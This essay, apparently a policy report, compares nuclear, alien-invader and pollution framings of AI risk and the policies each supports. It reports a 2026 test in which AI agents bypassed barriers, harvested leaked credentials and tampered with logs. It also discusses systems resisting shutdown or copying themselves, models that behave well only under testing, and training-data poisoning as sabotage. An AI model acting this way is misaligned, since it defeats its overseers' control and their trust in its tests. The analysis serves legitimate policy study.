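Hendrycks and colleagues expect every powerful country to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and to threaten to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear missiles useless, and that if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use the system peacefully. They could sabotage the project because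 the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centers, on companies with poor security and on a fragile supply of chips. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to start such a project.

A state would begin with mild measures and escalate if they failed:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work, for instance by tampering with the training data so that the model turns out badly.
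3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. The armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments keep this stable by telling each other what the steps of escalation are, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also suggest building the largest data centres far from cities and keeping advanced chips away from rogue states. Finally, they suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would make them less likely to attack a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots.

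Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, treats much of this as a forecast. In Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the argument is that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals whether or not anyone advises them to. That forecast could be correct and still describe a world governments should try to avoid.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In the Cold War, each side promised to retaliate if the other struck first. Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival that has done nothing but build AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

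But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The early Cold War has closer parallels. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet programme. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's programme but decided against it. Leaders may therefore tolerate a rival's dangerous project more readily than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a Soviet bomb threatened to end an American advantage, while a rival's superintelligence might mean permanent defeat.

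Both sides must also recognise the point at which sabotage becomes likely. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. That threshold is clearer than "AGI", which they agree is too vague to use. But companies are approaching it gradually, as Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of its research suggests. A Chinese intelligence analyst would have to guess that share from outside the company and then decide what percentage justified an attack.

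David Abecassis, another critic, fears that the final stage could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it takes months or years in most projections, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage and the cost of guarding against it would at least slow the project, and that a government that pressed on anyway would reveal its intentions.

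Rehman and colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, which is partly fair. But their scheme also depends on governments leaving their most valuable data centres open to attack, because protecting them heavily could look like preparing to seek dominance. Companies have ordinary reasons to want better protection, such as theft and criminal hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how deterrence could become dangerously unstable if they succeed, because it would depend on missiles alone once cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked.

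### An inspection agency for AI

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement organised by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. They wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Gibbons cites the statement as a case of people equating AI risk with nuclear risk. But the signatories compared only how seriously the world should take the risks and proposed no policy, so supporters of either a crash programme or a treaty could have signed it.

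Earlier that month, Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever had suggested more specifically that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many researchers have since taken up the idea. Hatz reviews studies of it, most of which also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI changes faster than international institutions do, and governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

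IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material by weight. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Software has no weight, and anyone who has a copy can make another, so researchers have focused instead on advanced chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare chips to uranium and want governments to keep track of them.

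Chips are harder to police than uranium, partly because they give off no radiation for a detector to find. They are also in everyday use across a large part of the economy, whereas the world has only 436 working nuclear reactors, by the count in Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). A finished model can also leave the data centre as a file, and if someone publishes that file, it is too late to control the chips that trained it. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in a study included in Hatz's review, arguing that checking limits on AI could become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

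*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what such an agreement might look like. Neither the United States nor China would have to slow down, but they would tell each other in advance about any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and would ban undeclared runs above that level. Data centre operators would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match.

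Even an agreement as modest as this could fail over inspections, as the talks on a complete nuclear test ban did in 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

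Daley's main argument is that with AI these difficulties make each other worse. An inspector with better AI tools can catch more cheating from the same records, but can also work out more of the other country's secrets. A government that fears this will hand over fewer records, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better inspection technology may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

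He also assumes that both countries want a warning, and he calls the lesson from arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to accept limits. Daley's agreement is therefore plausible if Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are short, but much less plausible if self-improving AI can make a lead last.

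### Will the country behind agree?

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and run all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

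The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the same period shows why an agreement is urgent. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when America had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. He argues that China now fears an American attack and needs to negotiate because it is behind. Ferguson wants the two countries to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

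Ferguson's own account of the Cold War makes this harder to believe. He acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, and China may also wait until it has caught up. Time is also short. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Makrehchi (2025) also warns in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so cheaply.

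### Who decides to use it?

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. Gibbons compares this with Altman's or Amodei's power to release a model that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful to the extent that it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. By the same reasoning, a law could require AI companies to get outside approval before releasing their most dangerous models.

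Releasing a model differs from launching a missile, though. A missile kills within the hour, while a model does its damage later, if some of its users turn it to malicious ends. Most of the others will use it for ordinary tasks such as writing emails. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool that people can go on improving. A rule about releases would also not cover a system that did harm while its developer was still testing it.

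A treaty on AI would also be harder because private companies own the most capable systems. Governments have owned nuclear weapons from the beginning, so they could make promises about weapons they held themselves. The United States could not promise China advance notice of every large training run unless it could compel American companies to provide that notice, and Trump's order of June 2026 leaves even pre-release testing voluntary.

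The nuclear industry also had to decide how much danger the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. That would be about 34,000 deaths a year across the United States, which many people would find shockingly high. But the public could see the number and dispute it, and Starr believed that in a democracy the engineer's job ended with supplying it.

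Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think AI companies have kept the alarm of the nuclear age but abandoned this discipline. They object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that companies and AI safety groups use the supposed arms race to set their own, looser limits. Starr worked during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Hegseth, by contrast, gave no figure for the risks he told the Pentagon to accept.

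### Why defenders keep the comparison

Hatz argues that researchers can learn from the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which critics often cite as a reason to reject the comparison. For example, working out why the IAEA's methods would fail on software shows what an AI agency would need to do instead. Nuclear strategists also developed precise ideas about threats and stability. And although the Baruch Plan failed, the United States used it to offer to give up the most powerful weapon in the world while no other country had it, so an equally drastic proposal for AI is not absurd on its face.

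Defenders of the comparison can also argue that rival powers have more experience restraining themselves with nuclear weapons than with any other technology. Rival powers never agreed to limit electricity or the steam engine. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for more than 40 years but still negotiated limits on tests, missiles and the spread of weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties were only one of the reasons, since American allies could also rely on American protection.

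This is a good reason to study how the two governments bargained. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better guide to inspecting private industry than any nuclear treaty, because its inspectors regularly visit commercial factories that make ordinary products.

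## What policies follow from treating AI as an invader?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because they usually treat AI as something that people hold and decide to use. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he calls AI an agent, not a tool, and says that it can make decisions by itself, while people decide whether nuclear energy produces cheap electricity or mass death.

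Invasion framing means describing AI as an alien or hostile outsider that arrives, escapes or takes over. People who see AI this way often compare it to an alien civilisation on its way to Earth. The framing can support several policies, depending on how the outsider gets in.

### A message from the aliens

An early version of the invader comparison appears in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article by the physicists Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The four scientists imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and people just asking the aliens to call when they got here and promising to "leave the lights on". They thought the world was treating AI more or less this way, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

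The aliens in this story haven't attacked anyone, and the scientists never say whether the aliens are friendly. The joke is about the people who get the message and do nothing.

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might one day take control. In *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) told Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee that people had treated this warning like an email from aliens and replied that humanity was out of the office. He added that humanity was now back and had read the email.

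Russell dropped the alien comparison when he explained the danger itself. He said that AI systems pursue objectives that people have specified badly. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who brought trouble on himself, with no enemy involved, by wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. For example, companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users.

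Russell asked for four rules:

- People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being.
- A kill switch must be used if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
- Systems that break the rules must come off the market.

Of these policies, only the kill switch looks like a defence against an intruder. Most are ordinary product regulation, and Russell compared safe AI to an aircraft's autopilot.

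### Harari's aliens, immigrants and mercenaries

Harari has used at least three versions of the image. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, which CleanTechnica (2024) summarises, he suggests that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", because the systems depend less and less on human designs. One of his examples is AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 and played a move its own developers could not explain. "Alien" here means hard to understand. Harari told an audience in Japan that AI is "alien, not evil", according to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

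At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AIs to immigrants rather than invaders (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said that millions of "AI immigrants" would arrive at the speed of light, without visas. Some would be useful doctors and teachers, but they would also take jobs, change the culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. Harari said he was not sure that such complaints were true of all human immigrants, but his comparison still relies partly on people's fear of foreigners.

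Comparing AI to an immigrant rather than an alien fleet raises the question of what legal status to grant it. Harari asked leaders whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property, sue and run companies. Corporations, rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India already have this status, but people make decisions for them, whereas an AI system could make its own. If it also owned the company it ran, an injured customer might have no human to hold responsible.

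Harari's third version is a story he calls part history and part myth. Vortigern, a king in Britain, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said leaders understand that a human mercenary might rebel, but plan to have AI fight their wars without considering that it could take power.

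The mercenary version of the invader metaphor fits the politics of the AI race best. In the traditional account, Vortigern invited Saxon mercenaries into Britain because he feared the Picts and Scots, and the Saxons then turned on him. A government that rushes AI into its armed forces to beat a rival takes the same risk, so the story is a reason to test the systems first.

### What reaches the public?

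Newspapers tend to leave out these distinctions. A news site for schools ran a piece on *Nexus* under the headline *Aliens will destroy us warns new book*. *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026) reports an interview in which Harari again explained the difference between a tool and an agent, but the headline quotes him as saying that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath".

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure how far newspapers portray AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each headline on nine features that they link to "AI anxiety". Some concern AI directly, such as making it the subject of the sentence or giving it a verb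 normally used for people, while others are common in clickbait, such as the future tense and frequent pronouns. They then combined the scores into an index from 0 to 10.

The number of headlines rose from 273 before ChatGPT's release to 1,409 after it, and the index rose by 10.6 per cent. The index fell by 6.8 per cent in the five national papers but rose by 61.4 per cent in the five regional ones. Part of the regional rise is probably due to a change in which papers were covering AI. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten, published roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before the release but only about a third afterwards. The index for the Manchester Evening News, which had barely covered AI before, rose by only 16 per cent.

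Sanguinetti and Palomo left metaphors for later research, so their index does not count comparisons of AI to aliens, despite the study's title. A headline like "Will AI take your job?" could score highly without a metaphor. They also found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after ChatGPT's release.

More recent evidence suggests that most Americans don't see AI as an invader. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,790 responses from a nationally representative sample asked to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" between May 2023 and August 2024. The responses generally portrayed AI as warm and competent. Over the period, its measured warmth rose by 41 per cent and its human-likeness by 34 per cent. "Thief" was among the 20 most common types of comparison, but so were "god" and "brain". The question was about how AI works,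 which may have steered people away from its dangers, and the responses predate the security incidents of 2026.

### Containment, a ban and a common front

The invasion image makes containment seem urgent, because an intruder that can copy itself is easiest to stop before it spreads. At the 2023 hearing where Russell testified, Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, includes his explanation that they were focused on a science fiction image of a machine out of control and replicating itself. He wanted a new agency to develop "countermeasures", including against a system that resists being turned off. He also wanted testing by outsiders and licences for high-risk development. He said that such harms might result from mistakes, "not malign intention".

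A second policy is not to build the most powerful systems. The astrophysicist Mario Livio noticed that Hawking had issued similar warnings about advanced aliens and advanced AI. In *Intelligent Machines*, Livio (2015) wrote that anyone who took both warnings seriously might conclude that people should neither search for such aliens nor try to build superior machines. Harari took a narrower position, telling The Nerve that nobody should race to superintelligence. He said he does not advocate stopping AI development, since existing AI can do a lot of good in medicine and transport.

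In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed, and called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2026), an automated analysis that shares the essay's title, objects that the alien image makes measures normally reserved for war seem legitimate. That is a fair warning about the image, but Yudkowsky also wrote that such a system could kill people without hating them, and his argument rests on his belief that nobody knows how to make it care about them. If he is right about that, the case for a halt doesn't depend on the alien comparison.

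A ban also fits poorly with the invader metaphor. Nobody on Earth can stop aliens from building a fleet, so the 2014 story is mainly an argument for preparing. People can prevent superintelligence only because they would be the ones building it.

The third policy is international unity. Harari argues in *Nexus* that alien intelligence threatens all humans, and that a united humanity can still build institutions to regulate it. A common enemy could give rivals such as the United States and China a reason to cooperate, while describing AI development as a race does not. But Harari later describes AIs as immigrants, and if they are loyal to Washington or Beijing, cooperation is difficult because each government may see its own AI as an ally and only the other's as an invader.

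### Who let it in?

Companies design AI systems, investors pay for them, and customers and governments choose to install them. Harari wrote in 2023 that "We have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth." Sanguinetti and Palomo object to the word "encountered" because it implies that people came across AI rather than made it, and so can't be expected to understand it and have only limited responsibility for what it does.

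The objection is a fair criticism of Harari's sentence but less so of his broader position, since he has proposed rules for the people in charge. In Fortune (2023) he suggested denying bots freedom of speech, forbidding AI to pose as human, and taxing major AI investments to pay for regulation. He also said that a company need not deploy everything it develops. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces an interview in which he explains why humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

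Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate, the people who build AI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. It says this focus also turns questions about lost jobs and biased algorithms into puzzles about consciousness and control.

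Some of the 2023 hearing supports this worry. Blumenthal called AI development "inexorable" and said that people could condemn or regret it, as if it were outside human control. But Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, named the companies at the same hearing and said his "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies. So the image of runaway machines did not stop the senators from proposing to regulate the people who make them.

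A vaccine gets inside the body as an invader does, but comparing AI to a vaccine also draws attention to the people who make and approve it. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* quotes someone whose mother could not believe that Siri was smart enough to kill her. The mother took the matter more seriously, and began writing to local politicians, after hearing AI compared to an untested vaccine injected into her house, car and health system.

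### Does the language misdirect regulation?

Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding, misdirect public concern and "derail legal and policy frameworks". The essay appeared within a week of Trump's speech on "super intelligence" at the United Nations. Sinha criticizes, for example, how journalists and security firms wrote of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" in reporting on a 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents got into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

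Sinha argues that a language model predicts plausible text and has no concept of truth, so such words attribute a mind to what is only computation. Calling an incident a "failure of containment" rather than a "breakout" could lead an investigator to ask who built the container and who approved the test, instead of what the model wanted.

A regulator can act only on that second set of questions. But avoiding the language of agency is harder than Sinha suggests. In the essay's own account of the incident, the agents "bypassed" barriers, "harvested" leaked credentials and "tampered" with logs. These verbs describe what happened, and a regulator would understand the incident less well without them. A regulator can report that the agents tampered with the logs and also that OpenAI was responsible for the test.

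### Carlsmith on fearing a different mind

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people are wrong to treat AI as a hostile outsider. He starts from what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk, which is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He likes the intuition, which he illustrates by saying that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, but he admits that the logic is far from airtight.

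Carlsmith's analogy, in which chimpanzees invent humans, is better than Harari's point that chickens don't control humans. Chickens never had a say in what humans would be like, whereas Carlsmith's chimpanzees could decide to wait before inventing them.

Carlsmith describes a documentary about a diver who slowly wins the trust of an octopus. He admires the diver's gentleness towards a creature so unlike himself, but notes that the diver was stronger and had little to fear. Carlsmith also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed and ate him. He wants people to remember both stories, because an AI system might be a fellow creature that deserves care and might also be dangerous.

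The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who warn about AI of "othering" it and of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this unconvincing but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. Carlsmith points out that someone who mistrusts every mind that doesn't share their values has a reason to seek extreme control over the world. In Yudkowsky's account, a dangerous AI would seek the same control.

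Policymakers have options besides defeating AI or surrendering to it. Carlsmith, in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, asks how agents with different values should treat each other and share power. A developer could restrict what a system can reach and still ask whether it deserves decent treatment. The restrictions would avoid the mistake of Timothy Treadwell, who relied on gentleness alone when he lived among grizzly bears and was killed by one.

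### Planning for an opponent

The best defence of adversarial language holds regardless of what AI feels. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, uses "rogue AIs" to mean powerful and dangerous systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the result. He asks how humanity can defend itself against them.

AlphaGo shows why it makes sense to plan for a capable system as an opponent even if it feels no hostility. The program felt nothing about the champion it beat, but he still had to expect a strong reply to every move, including replies no human would have thought of. Similarly, a developer who wants to keep a capable system inside a test network should expect it to find any gap that would help it finish its task. A barrier strong enough to hold a system that is trying to get out will also hold one that isn't, and it won't fail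 when the system's behaviour changes, as a barrier that relies on good behaviour would.

Strict containment makes a system slower to develop and less useful, and most of that effort is wasted if the system would have behaved well anyway. Containment is easiest to justify for the most capable systems and hard to justify for a program that sorts photographs.

Treating AI as an opponent supports Russell's kill switch, outside testing and limits on what a system can access. It doesn't justify excusing the developer, who has more control over a model than a general has over an enemy army. An AI company can retrain its model, at least partly inspect how it works, or decide not to build it.

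## What policies follow from treating AI risk as pollution or disaster?

Pollution framing means describing AI harm as a by-product that AI companies impose on others and do not pay for. Disaster framing means describing AI risk as a sudden accident or catastrophe, like an industrial disaster, to prevent, report and recover from. In both framings, the danger comes from a company's ordinary business and does not require an enemy.

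Comparisons of AI to pollution and to disaster are both common. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage between June 2020 and September 2023 in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. Writers in all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. At a House roundtable in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min, the Democrat Maxwell Frost used a disaster metaphor, fearing that Congress would fail to act and that in ten years "the house is on fire". Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, was concerned with literal pollution from AI's energy use and its effect on the climate.

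### Costs that fall on other people

An external cost falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. When a factory dumps waste in a river, it saves money and its customers get cheaper goods, while people downstream get ill. The factory's owners and customers don't wish anyone harm, but they have no financial reason to stop.

Data centres impose external costs in this sense. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how the electricity company AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 rise in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Electricity companies also have to build for demand that may never arrive, and households can end up paying for the unused capacity. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. The regulator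 could decide who should pay for the power lines without deciding whether AI was good or bad.

### From data pollution to an oil spill

The pollution metaphor reached AI partly through arguments about personal data. Mori and colleagues note that people have talked about "data pollution" since the 1980s, though some used the term only to mean poor-quality data.

The law professor Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, argued that mass surveillance in public places imposes an externality on the people being watched. He wanted anyone planning such surveillance to publish the plans and their likely effects, as American agencies do for projects that could damage the environment. He called these documents "Privacy Impact Notices" in *New Privacy Paper* (2014), a blog post about the draft. Under American environmental law, an agency must study the damage a project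 could do and publish its findings, but it can then go ahead anyway, so publication helps only if it embarrasses someone or gives opponents time to organise. Privacy Impact Notices would probably have the same limitation.

Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, accepted Froomkin's comparison to pollution but thought it identified the wrong victims. When political groups used Facebook's data to target false advertisements in the 2016 election, they mainly harmed everyone who had to live with the result, and much less the users whose data they took. Lawsuits deal badly with this kind of harm. People who fell ill from industrial smoke struggled to prove which chimney was responsible, and victims of leaked data have the same trouble. Consent doesn't help either, because most of the harm falls on people other than the one who clicks "agree". Some economists wanted companies to pay people for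 their data, but Ben-Shahar objected that this would only divide money between two parties who were polluting together.

His reasoning also applies to AI agents. A customer who sends an agent out on the internet has accepted the developer's terms, but the owner of a server that the agent breaks into has not.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared machine-written text to an oil spill, according to Making Science Public. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender (2024) describes the web as an ecosystem in which spills in one area can spread to others. In August 2023, for example, the author Jane Friedman reported that someone was selling books of machine-generated text on Amazon under her name. The fakes also appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a book site that takes information from Amazon. Whoever uploaded the books stood to make money from them, but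 Friedman had to use her social media following to get them removed.

Some of the damage Bender describes is harder to see than an oil spill, and it can't be traced to a single chatbot answer the way a spill can be traced to one tanker. In *Information is Relational* (2024), she argues that chatbots would do harm even if all their answers were right. Someone who looks up a medical question through a search engine can see whether a page comes from the Mayo Clinic or from a charlatan, but a chatbot blends its sources into one answer, so its users can't tell them apart and over time lose practice at judging sources.

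Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, argues for calling mass-produced AI images and videos "information pollution" instead of "slop". "Pollution" keeps the complaint about quality that "slop" expresses, but also raises the question of who released the material. Hopke's answer includes the companies whose algorithms reward material that upsets people.

### Permits, taxes and liability

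Ben-Shahar takes three tools from environmental law. A government can limit the harmful activity, usually by requiring permits. For AI, a permit might be a licence to train or release a model above a certain level of capability. A government can also charge a Pigouvian tax on the activity, ideally equal to the harm done to others. Or it can make polluters pay for damage after it happens, and require them to carry insurance so that they can cover the cost.

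Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI. A tax can change what companies do, compensate the people AI harms, and pay for the inspectors who enforce other AI rules. A tax is also easier to get through the US Senate, where it can pass by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. His tax would spread AI's profits more widely, but it would give companies little reason to make their models safer.

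Choosing what to tax is the hard part. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several possibilities, including data centre electricity, carbon emissions, the number of computing operations, and the "tokens", or pieces of text, that companies sell to users. All of these are fairly easy to count, but none measures danger well. A million words of homework help would be taxed as much as a million words of hacking instructions. Carbon taxes avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Faivre and Cen accept that a tax may work poorly for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that companies could move their computing to places with lower taxes.

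Liability needs no such measure in advance, because a court can wait and see what harm occurs.

### A release worth $15 million

Suppose a company can earn $15 million by releasing a model, and the release has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million.

On average, the release causes $5 million more in harm than it earns the company. A company that must pay for all the harm expects to lose that $5 million, so it holds the model back. This works even if its managers don't care about the victims and no regulator understands the model.

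Now suppose the company has only $500 million to lose. It cannot pay more than that, however large the claims, so its expected cost falls to 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million. It expects a profit of $5 million and releases the model, although the model is as dangerous as before. The release stops being profitable only when the company has at least $750 million to lose, because 2 per cent of $750 million is $15 million, which equals the expected gain before liability.

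| Situation | Company's expected cost | Expected profit or loss | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $15 million profit | Yes |
| Full liability, and the company can pay | $20 million | $5 million loss | No |
| Full liability, but only $500 million to lose | $10 million | $5 million profit | Yes |
| The company can pay, but victims can prove their case only half the time | $10 million | $5 million profit | Yes |
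| Compulsory insurance for the full $1 billion, at a fair price | $20 million | $5 million loss | No |

The fourth row is Ben-Shahar's chimney problem. Difficulty in proving what caused a harm weakens liability as much as a company's inability to pay does, and it also weakens liability for rich companies.

Compulsory insurance solves the bankruptcy problem only if the insurer knows the odds. An insurer that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would charge $10 million, and the company would go ahead. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

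The largest AI companies could pay a $1 billion claim. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so for the worst risks every developer is in the same position as the developer with $500 million, which could not pay the $1 billion claim in full. Lawsuits would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone.

### Smoke does not know about the inspector

Pollution is a good model for frequent, measurable harm, such as fake books, scam messages or strain on the power supply. A regulator can measure the harm, set a price on it, and raise the price if there is still too much. If the first price is wrong, the mistake costs money and the regulator can correct it the following year. This approach doesn't suit irreversible losses, because changing the price afterwards can't undo them.

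The comparison also assumes that the pollutant doesn't respond to being measured. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a misaligned AI model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it. A tax based on the test results would then favour the misaligned model.

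Environmental law has stronger tools than taxes. Governments banned leaded petrol, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. So someone who sees AI as pollution can still favour a ban on the most dangerous systems. But they have to argue for that ban separately, since pollution policy usually aims to keep a useful activity going with less damage.

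### Chernobyl, the Hindenburg and the aeroplane

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him governments would regulate AI only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986 during a safety test. Its operators had switched off some of the protections, but the reactor also had a design flaw that officials knew about and had not properly explained to the operators. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn others of any nuclear accident that could affect them.

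In early 2026 Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, warned that commercial pressure to release AI products risked a Hindenburg-style disaster. The Hindenburg, a German airship full of hydrogen, caught fire in New Jersey in 1937 and killed 36 people, and the passenger airship industry never recovered. Wooldridge feared that AI could lose public trust just as suddenly. His comparison gives AI companies a selfish reason to be careful, since an accident at one company could ruin the others too.

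The crash of the British airship R101 in 1930 killed 48 people, more than the Hindenburg disaster, but newsreel cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning. A government that waits for a disaster before it acts may therefore overlook a deadlier accident and respond to one with more dramatic footage.

Aviation is the more hopeful comparison. Investigators study each serious crash to prevent the next one, and under international rules their reports are not supposed to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who do so promptly usually avoid a penalty. Airlines can therefore learn from near misses as well as crashes. In 2020, the researcher Sean McGregor cited aviation as the model for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

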